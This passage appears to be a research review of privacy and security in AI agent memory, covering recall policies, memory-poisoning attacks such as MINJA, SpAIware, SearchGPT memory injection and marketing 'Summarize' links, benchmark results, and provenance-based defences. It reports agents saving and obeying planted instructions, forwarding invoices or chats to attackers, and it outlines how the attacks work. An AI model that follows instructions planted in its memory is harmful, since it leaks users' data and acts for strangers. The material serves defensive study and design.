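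Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system, not the agent using it, should enforce privacy rules. An agent will use whatever helps it finish its task, and a malicious document can mislead it. A user may also connect several agents to the same memory, and protection would then be only as good as the least careful agent. Their argument is persuasive, but the memory system still needs an accurate description of the task and the recipient, which it often has to get from the agent.

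Withholding an item before the model sees it also protects it better than an instruction such as "never mention the pregnancy". *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could work out from a model's replies that a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, was in its context window. Memories could leak even when no reply mentioned them, because they changed the statistical pattern of the model's wording.

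### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

A filter that judges one item at a time can't catch a secret spread over several items. Yang and colleagues built 288 cases of this kind. For example, a date, a booking code and a public directory together reveal that a user is in counselling. An agent then carried out an everyday task that didn't require the secret. With six different memory systems, the agent revealed the whole secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When the model received the full history instead, it did so in 22.9%.

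The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the memory systems protected anyone, because in some cases a system had failed to store or retrieve one of the pieces. The researchers then tried five deliberate protections on two of the systems, A-Mem and MemGPT.

| Protection | Secrets revealed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Secrets revealed, MemGPT | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
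| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Mask personal details in the notes | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Remove names and codes that link notes | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieve only one note | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

In the most revealing of these experiments, the researchers replaced each shared name or code with a different label in every note, so the model could no longer tell that the notes concerned the same person. The model revealed fewer secrets, even when the service, place and date were all still visible. The links between notes therefore need protection as well as the notes themselves. However, removing the links also made the agent refuse more requests and give less helpful answers on tasks that needed the content of the notes.

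Filtering the finished answer looks best, but the researchers gave the filter a description of what each task permitted the agent to share, which a real filter might not have. Task completion rose mainly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Completion was low throughout, and the table's results come from one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so a stronger model could behave differently.

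Still, the experiment supports checking the complete message before it goes to an outsider, since no check at the time of saving could have found the secret.

### When the agent needs the sensitive fact

An agent can have a low leak rate simply because it makes little use of its memories. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, irrelevant memories affected GPT-4o's responses in only 13% of cases, but the model also failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar leak rate, 18%, but failed to use helpful memories in only 2% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both.

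Stricter search has the same problem. The researchers raised the similarity score a memory needed before the software showed it to the model. At the strictest setting they report, average leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the relevant memories, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures rose from 19% to 27%.

Even a small rise in such failures can be serious when they involve health facts. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) writes that Google aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks. This is considerate when a user with a diagnosis of depression asks for film suggestions. But people who ask for lunch ideas rarely think to mention their allergies again, so an agent that followed the rule strictly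 could suggest a peanut dish to a user it had been told was allergic to peanuts.

A recall policy that withholds anything doubtful, like the one Goel and colleagues tested, carries the same risk. What the software does in doubtful cases should depend on the harm each mistake would cause. Let p be the chance that the task needs the fact, H the harm of leaving it out, and D the harm of using it needlessly. The software should show the fact to the model when

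p × H > (1 − p) × D

When an agent orders food for a user with a peanut allergy, there might be a 5% chance that the allergy matters, with a harm of 1,000 if the agent ignores it and 10 if the agent mentions it unnecessarily. The expected harm is 50 from withholding the allergy and 9.5 from showing it, so the software should show it. When the agent writes to an employer for a user with epilepsy, the chance that the diagnosis matters might be 1%, with a harm of 100 from omitting it and 500 from disclosing it. The expected harm is then 1 from withholding the diagnosis and 495 from showing it, so the software should withhold it. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but rough values are enough to show that a single rule for all health data would either withhold the allergy or disclose the epilepsy.

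The designer can lower D by letting tasks use a fact without receiving the fact itself. The software could keep the diagnosis in a sensitive tier and give tasks that involve food only the instruction "No peanuts in food orders". An instruction such as "Never suggest that the user drive" reveals more, so only travel-planning tasks should receive it.

If it is still unclear whether the agent should use a saved note, the software can ask the user privately before the agent acts. The user can answer a message such as "You have a saved health note that may affect this order. Use it?" in a few seconds, without revealing anything to the caterer.

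## How planted memories manipulate agents

Recall rules control where a true fact goes, but they don't help when a stranger has planted a false one. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) explains with an example why memory makes prompt injection worse. A stranger emails an agent the false claim that its user wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference could leak every invoice from then on.

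A memory planted by an email remains after the email is deleted, and it affects the agent in a later session, when the email is no longer in the context window. A filter that looks for injected instructions in the current conversation then finds only a saved note, which may read like something the user said, such as "User wants invoices copied to this address". *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on securing agent memory, concludes that such filters are not enough. The attacker also has to succeed only once. Ordinary prompt injection needs the malicious text in the context window every time, as *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out.

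A planted memory is less likely than a fresh injection to work on any one task, but it adds danger because it gets repeated chances to work. When Yang and colleagues used simple attack text, agents did what the attacker wanted in 21–25% of the sessions in which they first read it and in 8–21% of later sessions.

### Routes into the store

An agent can save outside content to memory in several ways. It may obey an instruction on a web page to remember something. If its operator has told it to note anything useful, it may record a stranger's claim because the claim looks useful. Automatic summaries can mix a stranger's claims with the user's, and a skill the agent writes after a task can include a step that a stranger introduced.

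Dash and colleagues tested these routes with 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, which ran the same language model. Averaged over the kinds of attack, the planted content reached OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Content that reached memory affected a related request in a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

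Since both agents ran the same model, the gap must come largely from the software around it. Hermes saves memories more readily and loads them into the opening instructions of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent decides to search. Automatic loading also protects a user with a peanut allergy, so a designer can't simply give it up. But a tier that loads automatically needs the strictest limits on who can write to it.

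An attacker can plant a memory without unusual access. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) did so through ordinary incoming email in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. In their example, an attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed, and the agent stores the new address and later sends the colleague's mail there. Across five agents and four models, about 98% of attempts got into memory, and the planted memories took effect about 60% of the time on average.

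### The first attacks on ChatGPT

About a month after ChatGPT introduced saved memories, a security researcher showed that outsiders could write them. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a shared document and an uploaded image both planted false memories. Web pages failed at first, but two workarounds sometimes succeeded. The researcher could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

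OpenAI closed the May 2024 report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. The researcher disagreed because false memories corrupt the user's profile and affect all later conversations.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page planted an instruction in the memory ChatGPT keeps for a user of its macOS app. From then on, the app sent everything the user typed and every reply to the attacker's server, even in new chats. In September 2024 OpenAI closed the channel that carried the data out, but web pages could still write memories.

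ChatGPT also had a barrier between web pages and memory. A second model, which could not see the user's memories, read the pages and reported back. The security company Tenable describes a way around this barrier in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. The second model could pass an attacker's instructions to the main one, so a comment under a popular article could alter the memories of anyone who asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. Such a barrier protects memory only if the main model's software also treats the second model's report as outside content.

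### MINJA and shared stores

When an agent's users all share one memory store, they can attack each other. A hospital might want a shared store so that the agent can reuse its answer to one doctor's question when another doctor asks something similar.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants memories in an agent just by asking it questions. In a medical example, the questions lead the agent to store worked examples that use one patient's records to answer questions about another. When a doctor later asks about the second patient, the agent retrieves and imitates those examples, and may return the first patient's prescription.

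The researchers attacked agents that handle medical records, shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions planted a malicious record in the agent's memory, and the agents used the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of later test questions. The second figure ranged from 57% when the attack swapped one patient for another to 99% for one of the shopping agents.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack under conditions they considered more realistic. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory store, but only 6.67% of the time when the store already held six genuine memories, two of them about the patient under attack. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three.

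The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues also added harmless records, and increasing these from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69% to 31% on one set of medical records. The rate for the shopping agent stayed at about 98%. The harmless records in their study did not concern the patient or product under attack, whereas in the retest two correct memories about the right patient competed for three places.

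Correct information on the same subject therefore seems to give more protection than a large store does, but a new patient or supplier has no such information yet. The retest also used only one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack, so its figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a working hospital.

Giving each user a separate store blocks this route unless the attacker takes over somebody's account. It also prevents some accidents. *PerMIT* notes that a shared store can contaminate one user's results with another's material even when nobody intends harm.

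### Companies that planted recommendations

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026), in *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different attempts to plant such memories by 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Typically, a website offered a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trustworthy source.

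All of the companies were real businesses, and some used free software made for creating such buttons. Microsoft counted only attempts, and nobody knows how many users got biased advice. Microsoft says results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

These links cause problems for a store that sorts items by source, because the planted text arrives in the user's input box. A provenance label would probably say "user", although the user may have read only the word "Summarize". Trust in a website can also spread further than the company intended. An assistant that treats a health site as authoritative may give extra weight to a stranger's comment on that site.

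### What the benchmarks count as success

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure the effects of planted memories in different ways. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) puts attack text into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. It tests six models and measures separately whether the model saved the false memory, whether it was retrieved in a later conversation, and whether the model used it.

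In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten language models, each case with a question designed to bring out the planted memory. Yang and colleagues added attack text to one result that an agent read, then let the agent continue with ordinary email, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks. They used five memory systems and 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Result without defences |
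|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, *Hidden in Memory* | The agent saves, retrieves and uses the false memory in a later conversation on a related topic | 41–74% |
| The same, for actions such as handling files | The agent saves and retrieves the false memory, then acts on it in a related task | 3–66% |
| Gao and colleagues | The final answer matches the one the attacker wanted | 55–67% |
| Yang and colleagues, *MemoryDojo*, by run | The agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session | 15–46% with simple attack text, 30–71% with tuned text |
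| The same, by task | The agent carries out the attacker's aim in a given later task | 8–21% with simple attack text, 9–46% with tuned text |

The MemoryDojo figures in the table come from sequences within one area of work, run with GPT-5.6 Luna. Their rate per task is low partly because it includes tasks for which the planted memory was irrelevant. Pulipaka and colleagues also report that false memories led to harmful actions in 60–89% of cases, but that figure assumes the agent has already saved and retrieved the memory. The complete attack succeeded only 3% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly because that model rarely saved such memories. For unrelated requests, complete attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against any model.

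The researchers also tested live products with some attacks that had already worked. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This confirms that the products were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often a typical attack would succeed, because these attacks were chosen for having worked before. The results also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

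### Which tiers attackers reach, and for how long

Attackers can most easily plant text in records that the software saves automatically. In MemoryDojo, four of the five memory systems kept at least part of the planted text in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which saves only selected facts, did so in 61%.

An accurate record of events should include what the agent read, so keeping planted text is not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when a search returns it as knowledge. Graphiti, one of the four systems, retrieved planted material in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short extracted facts instead of the original passages. Designers can create the same separation deliberately by keeping full conversation records for auditors and excluding them from the agent's everyday searches.

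Attackers can also plant harmful skills. In tests by Dash and colleagues, 58% of attempts to do this in Hermes succeeded, and 62% of the planted skills later affected its behaviour. Hermes also revises its skills, treating any step that ran without an error as sound, so it may build later improvements around the harmful step. A read-only block is much safer, because none of these attacks can change a tier that the agent can't write to.

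A long life gives a planted memory more chances to act. If it has a chance q of taking effect in each later task, and the tasks are independent, its chance of taking effect at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5%, that is 23% after five tasks, 64% after 20 and 95% after 60.

Results from MemoryDojo show the same effect, though less strongly. In one test, each agent began with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation in memory. With a system called Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs. The formula predicts about 68% for runs of that length, so the successful attacks must have clustered in certain runs.

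In most systems the effect faded over dozens of sessions. In Letta it continued to affect about 15% of tasks, probably because the planted text had reached the blocks that are always in the context window. But when harmless history had already filled Letta's memory, the attack never took effect.

An expiry date reduces how many tasks a planted memory can affect, but only if it also applies to copies. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the claim. With tuned attack text, at least one such copy appeared in 63% of the sessions in which a system called A-MEM retrieved planted material. If every copy got a new 30-day expiry date, the claim could stay in memory indefinitely, so a copy should keep the expiry date of its source.

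Planted memories are hard to remove cleanly. *MemSecBench* (2026) follows 310 cases from the planting of a memory, through its effects, to an attempt to remove it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) reports that repairs in that benchmark often deleted harmless memories along with the malicious one.

Giving every memory a short lifetime would also delete the correct memories that compete with false ones. A better rule is to keep unconfirmed claims from outside content only briefly and what the user has said for longer.

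### Why screening misses plain false facts

One defence is to check each text for signs of an attack before the agent saves it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that used recognisable commands or similar patterns, and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless text. But it caught only 42.5% of attacks that looked like ordinary information, such as a false fact or an invented record of a past success. Adapting the tool to memory poisoning did not improve it.

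A checker cannot tell from the wording alone whether "The supplier's account number is 4471" is true. It needs to know who provided the number and whether the supplier uses that account. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which should find many of the marketing buttons but would miss a sentence like the one about the account number.

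Telling the checker to look for one specific attack helps only against that attack. Dong and colleagues wrote a prompt for spotting claims that one patient's data was now under another patient's name. It caught 131 of 135 malicious questions about one set of medical records, but none of the 135 in the shopping test. A more general prompt, to look for any potential risk, caught 123 of the malicious medical questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

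Sunil and colleagues used models to help score how trustworthy each new memory was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 with perfect scores, and 54 of those were planted. Both models are old, but a newer one would still have to judge the account number without knowing where it came from.

Attackers can also adjust to a defence. Pulipaka and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 improved instructions for rejecting false memories, which cut the success rate for planting them from 95% to 6%. When they tuned the attack against those instructions, the rate rose to 65%.

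Comparing a new item with what the store already contains works better. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this consistency check reduced the share of corrupted answers from 63% to 20% overall and barely affected ordinary accuracy. It cut the rate from 45% to 5% when the planted memory was a single, directly false record. It was less effective against memories that stay harmless until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report, and left 28% of answers corrupted in those cases. Combining several defences brought the overall rate down to about 11%.

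Such a check is worth having, but it needs an earlier account number to compare against, and the first invoice from a new supplier has none. With an existing supplier, a genuine change of bank produces the same mismatch as a fraudulent one, so somebody has to confirm the change with the supplier.

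## Limiting what a memory can do by where it came from

Screening can't easily catch a false fact such as "The supplier's account number is 4471" because the sentence reads the same whether the user typed it or a stranger emailed it. Karunanidhi's *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that a screening system which did well against planted instructions caught none of 360 planted false facts. But the software around the model can record how each piece of text arrived and limit what the resulting memory can do. It can then hold a payment to an account number that came from a stranger's email, without judging whether the number is correct.

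### From label to gate

The software labels each item with its origin when it writes the item to memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses four origins: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, and untrusted outside content. The label depends only on the channel the text came through, not on its wording, so adding "[Finance-verified]" to an email does not change the email's label.

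Text planted through a "Summarize" button arrives in the user's own input box, so choosing the right channel for it takes some care. *PerMIT* treats pasted text as outside content, and a designer should treat text filled in by a link the same way.

The label also has to stay with the information. If the agent reads the supplier's email and writes itself a note, "Supplier account: 4471", the note keeps the email's label even though the agent wrote it. The same rule applies when a trusted tool processes text from the email, because the tool's output is no more trustworthy than the email.

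Consolidation must then avoid merging memories that have different trust levels. The account number the user gave last year and the one from the email should stay in separate entries, even though they concern the same supplier.

Finally, before carrying out an action, the software traces each value in it to the memory it came from and checks whether that memory's origin is trusted enough for the action's risk. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which outside content is enough to support looking something up, but purchases, password changes and actions with effects on the outside world need a value that the user has confirmed. The agent can therefore mention account 4471 in an answer, but a confirmation gate blocks any payment to it until the user approves that exact number.

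A trusted label affects what a memory is allowed to do, but it doesn't show whether the memory is accurate. The user may have mistyped the old account number, and the stranger's email may be correct.

### How consolidation erases origins

Most memory systems lose track of where information came from when they rewrite what the agent has read. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because a summary turns many sourced episodes into one statement with no source.

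Xu and colleagues describe a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. Consolidation can store this instruction as "user workflow memory", as if the user had established the habit. In one of their tests, 99% of the malicious cases produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history or as an approved procedure, but only 8% led to a harmful action. Counting only harmful actions would have made the memory system look fairly safe.

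Zhan and colleagues tested memory writers on 350 pairs of conversations that differed only in who made a claim. When the source gave no authority for the intended use, the memory writers dropped 74% of the claims, kept 8% with their limits intact, and upgraded 18% to something the agent could act on. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from dropping claims. When the researchers told a simple memory writer to keep the claim, upgrades rose from 22% to 56%. When they also told it to record who had said what and whether the user had endorsed it, upgrades fell to 10%.

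Consolidation removes expressions of doubt as well as sources. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), someone remarks in passing that Alice has been promoted to administrator. Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, turned each of the five phrasings of this remark into a confident statement, while a store that kept the original words did not. An access-control agent then relied on the confident statement to let Alice into systems she had no right to use.

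This can happen without an attacker. Kwon built sessions in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role in a session the agent never saw. The agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the session mentioned the change, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none of her requests.

Kwon also varied the wording of the stored claim. Attributing it to a user made little difference for most of the five models, and falsely attributing it to a "system of record" worked as well as a bare assertion. Adding "probably" stopped two models from granting access and made the other three do so less often, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. The models responded to how confident a memory sounded and mostly ignored its source. The scenarios are small and artificial and several of the models are old, so this pattern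 matters more than the exact rates.

In one of Kwon's tests, asking the memory writer to preserve doubt cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%, without weakening statements that people had made confidently. This is worth doing to reduce honest mistakes, but it does little against an attacker, who can state a lie confidently.

A programming mistake can also erase the record of where a memory came from. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a consolidation stage that rebuilt each merged item from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any provenance not on the list. The system's developers now have an automatic test that fails if a merge loses provenance. Agents without a memory feature need similar care, because they summarise long sessions to free space in the context window, and *Compaction Laundering* (2026) finds that these summaries lose provenance too.

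*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording of a retrieved memory can't recover provenance the system has already discarded. Xu and colleagues confirmed this by filtering memories for signs of their source after an ordinary summary. The attack rate did not change.

### Labels a model sees and rules the software enforces

A designer whose labels survive consolidation can show them to the model and hope it takes notice, or have the software enforce them.

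Showing models a memory's source and what it can authorise can work surprisingly well. Zhan and colleagues first gave seven models a memory without its source. The models acted on it in 50.3% of the cases where the source did not permit the action and 49.4% of those where it did, so they evidently couldn't tell the cases apart. Describing the source in the memory's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise lowered it to 5.8%, and using both lowered it to 2.7%. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took 13.4% of the forbidden actions with both.

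Other results are much worse. Xu and colleagues found that attacks on small open models succeeded 97–100% of the time in two tests where the memory text described its source but no gate enforced limits based on that source. Kwon found that an "unverified" tag only partly reduced wrong decisions, while an instruction to distrust the memory made every model refer every request to a person, even when the memory was right.

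In November 2026, Motwani compared shown and enforced labels in *Ask, Forget, Repair*. Six current models each acted as a back-office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, handling details such as payout accounts and billing contacts for twenty invented companies. In each run, the user stated 20 details, another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, and an attacker planted 30 items in such documents. Ten of the planted items were instructions to copy material to an outside address, ten contradicted the user, and ten supplied a detail the user had never given. Over five runs, each model faced 150 planted items.

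The software used no labels, showed the model labels giving each entry's trust level and sources, or both showed and enforced those labels. Under enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action by itself, the user's own values outranked all others, and a request that acted on an untrusted value needed approval. The simulated user approved a planted value one time in ten. Motwani also ran the same workload without planted items to measure the drawbacks of these controls.

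| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct without involving the user, no attacker: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
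| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Much of the difference between the undefended models came from what they saved. Llama saved every planted item. The other five together saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded planted documents and 53% of the plainly worded ones, so whether they saved anything depended heavily on whether the text looked like an attack.

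In all 990 cases where a model relied on memory and could see both trusted and untrusted entries, it picked a trusted one. When only untrusted memory was available and the request would have a real effect, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used it, while Luna used it in 10% of cases, Terra in 68%, and Llama in 347 of 349.

These results partly reconcile the earlier ones, since labels work for models that respect them. An operator can't be sure in advance that a model will respect them, and an update could change its behaviour. Enforcement removes that uncertainty. The attacks that still succeeded against Llama all involved a planted value that the simulated user had approved. When the user never approved one, no attack succeeded against any model.

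Motwani's attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt to the defence, so the success rates without enforcement are lower bounds. The enforced rules don't depend on how a memory is worded, but an attacker could still write a more persuasive value for the user to approve.

### What the proofs guarantee

Two of these designs have computer-checked proofs. Each proof shows that certain attacks are impossible if certain assumptions hold, so a designer needs to know which attacks are covered and what is assumed.

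Louck's design, called origin-bound authority, blocks three ways of making untrusted content look trustworthy. An agent can rewrite the content as its own note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant it in several places to fake agreement. Labels that stay with the information block the first two. To block the third, the design counts agreement only between trusted sources that are independent of each other. For example, an agent can use a new account number for a payment if both the company's supplier register and the bank confirm it. Otherwise the user has to approve the payment, and the approval covers one use of one tool with that account number and amount.

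Louck wrote the design in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough that a program can explore every state they can reach. In a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, the program checked all 3,270 reachable states. Untrusted content did not cause a consequential action in any of them without two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval. A further check showed that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Part of the argument that this also holds for larger memories was done by hand.

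The proof assumes that every origin label is correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output gets the wrong label, which is why the design requires two sources. In Louck's tests, one compromised source was not enough for an attack to succeed, but 67% of attacks succeeded with two independent compromised sources. The guarantee covers only actions, not answers, so it would not have stopped companies from planting recommendations that bias an assistant's advice.

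*PerMIT* also controls what the main model may read. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memories and returns only a handle, a token that stands for the content without revealing it. Suppose an agent found a dentist's phone number on the web, and the user later says, "Email Dr. Lee's number to my sister," and types the sister's address. The agent can fill in the address, because the user typed it, and use the handle as the message. Before anything is sent, the gate shows the user the exact text behind the handle. The user can approve the text if it is "555-0100", or reject it if it is an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The main model never reads that instruction, because it only has the handle.

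The first of *PerMIT*'s two theorems, Action Integrity, states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user approved, character for character, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs of the agent:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are runs with the same starting point, user input, timing and random choices but different outside content. DT records everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is what the agent did. If the displays and decisions match in both runs, the agent's behaviour matches too, so an attacker can influence the agent only through something that appears at the gate.

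Lean, a computer proof checker, has verified both theorems for runs of any length with a single user. The theorems assume that labels follow sources, that stored entries never change, and that the gate displays content faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that people mean what they approve. Neither theorem shows that an approved value is correct or that a real product matches the mathematical model.

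*PerMIT* describes an example of that last gap in another defence, a policy meant to block outgoing messages once an agent had read untrusted content. Attacks still succeeded in 2 of 20 cases in each of two set-ups. When the agent searched its email, the program recorded the session as untrusted in one place, but the check on outgoing messages read another.

The designs also differ in what an approval permits.

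| Design | What can support a payment | How far an approval reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Louck | The user's words, a trusted tool with trusted inputs, two independent trusted sources, or an approval | One specific action |
| *PerMIT* | Only values the user typed or approved | Any later use of that value with that tool, while the approved copy remains |
| *Ask, Forget, Repair* | The user's statements or an approval | Later requests too, because the value becomes a user statement |

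*PerMIT*'s reusable approvals save effort, but they don't record what the value was for. If someone approves account 4471 for paying one supplier, the gate will also accept it for paying another. One-time approvals avoid this but interrupt the user more often. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, also tie each approval to one exact action. Their proof depends on seven conditions about how the agent is deployed, and they have not yet tested how well the design works.

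For payments, a good compromise would be to tie the approval to both the account and the supplier. Next month's invoice would then go through without another prompt, but an invoice from anyone else would need one.

### Merging without spreading distrust

Giving a merged memory the lowest trust level of anything that went into it is safe, but applying this rule carelessly makes the memory system almost useless. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the least permissive label of any source in the whole conversation, forbidden actions and successful legitimate tasks both fell to 5.1%. Nearly every conversation contained something untrusted, so nearly every memory was given a restrictive label.

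In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, the software could merge entries with different trust levels when the models were only shown the labels. A user would supply an account number, consolidation would merge it with an untrusted note on the same supplier, and the combined entry would become untrusted. The next time the model needed the number, it asked again. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 55 of 130 exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already said, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 did. Enforcement banned such merges, which explains why the careful models did better under it than when they only saw the labels.

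An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting any note about a supplier. This would downgrade what the user had said, even if nobody believed the note.

Keeping entries apart works when they start out separate, but a summary that mixes several sources needs finer labels. Xu and colleagues attach trust to each claim, so in "The user pays this supplier monthly, to account 4471", the schedule can keep the user's authority while the account number gets only the authority of the email it came from. *MemLineage* (2026) records links between each entry and its sources, gives each link a strength, and blocks a sensitive action if a strong enough link leads back to outside content.

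Labelling each claim separately blocks fewer legitimate actions than labelling whole entries, but it depends on working out which source influenced which claim. Louck's version of a lineage defence treated memories as trusted when it couldn't establish a link, and 47% of disguised attacks got through. When Louck made it refuse in doubtful cases, it blocked legitimate actions whose source was unclear. A designer can label preferences claim by claim and use the stricter whole-entry rule for payments and access, where a mistake does more harm.

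### The cost when nobody is attacking

With enforcement on, all six models in Motwani's experiment completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. They all reached the same figure because of the test's design. Each run without an attacker had 105 requests with a known right answer and relied on 15 genuine facts from outside documents. The agent had to involve the user the first time an action depended on each of those facts, so 15 of the 105 requests (14%) involved the user.

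After each exchange, the software stored the value as the user's own, so the user never had to supply it again. The user's work therefore depends almost entirely on how many different outside facts the agent relies on, rather than how often it uses them. If the same 15 facts served 1,000 requests, the agent would involve the user in 1.5% of them.

The kind of interruption varied by model. When a stored value was labeled untrusted, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user for the detail. Llama always tried to use the stored value, so the software showed about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests. Confirming a number on the screen is probably less work than finding it. If approved requests count as successes, Llama completed 96% correctly.

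This would be harder with real users than with the simulated user, which always gave the right answer immediately. A real user asked for a supplier's account number might copy the attacker's number from the latest email from the supplier, and the software would then store it as trusted.

Louck reports no loss of usefulness, which differs from the 14% figure mostly because of how losses are counted. Louck's score covers legitimate actions that trusted sources support. An action based on unsupported outside content still needs a one-time confirmation, which the score does not count as a loss.

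Other ways of limiting untrusted memories can block far more legitimate actions. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, study agents whose own notes misstate what the user has allowed, for instance by omitting that the user later withdrew a permission. According to Motwani, they found that filtering memories by source reduced unauthorised actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a gate lets the user release information that a filter would withhold.

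Karunanidhi found a similar problem with ranking trusted memories above untrusted ones in search results. The original setting was too weak to have any effect. The corrected setting worked by excluding all untrusted content, which is harmless only if that content is never useful. Agents that handle email need outside content all the time, so it is better to leave it in the search results and restrict what it can authorise.

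By contrast, *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on long, harmless conversations and found that none measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers. Provenance checking used no extra tokens, but it also never intervened, and the test had no confirmation step. These results suggest that labels have little effect on accuracy or token use in an assistant that mostly talks with its user, but not necessarily in one that pays invoices.

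### Expiry and repair

In Motwani's experiment, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, including genuine details that the agent needed later. When the rules were enforced, the agent could not find the right detail for 1% to 7% of requests, partly because some models had never saved it. Confirmed entries no longer expire, so when an outside fact that the agent has often mentioned is about to expire, the software could ask the user to confirm it.

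An operator may discover an attack afterwards and want to undo it. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item and tried to remove the memories based on those documents. With labels, this removed all the planted items that the agent had saved. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of them remained, because the agent's notes didn't record which document they came from.

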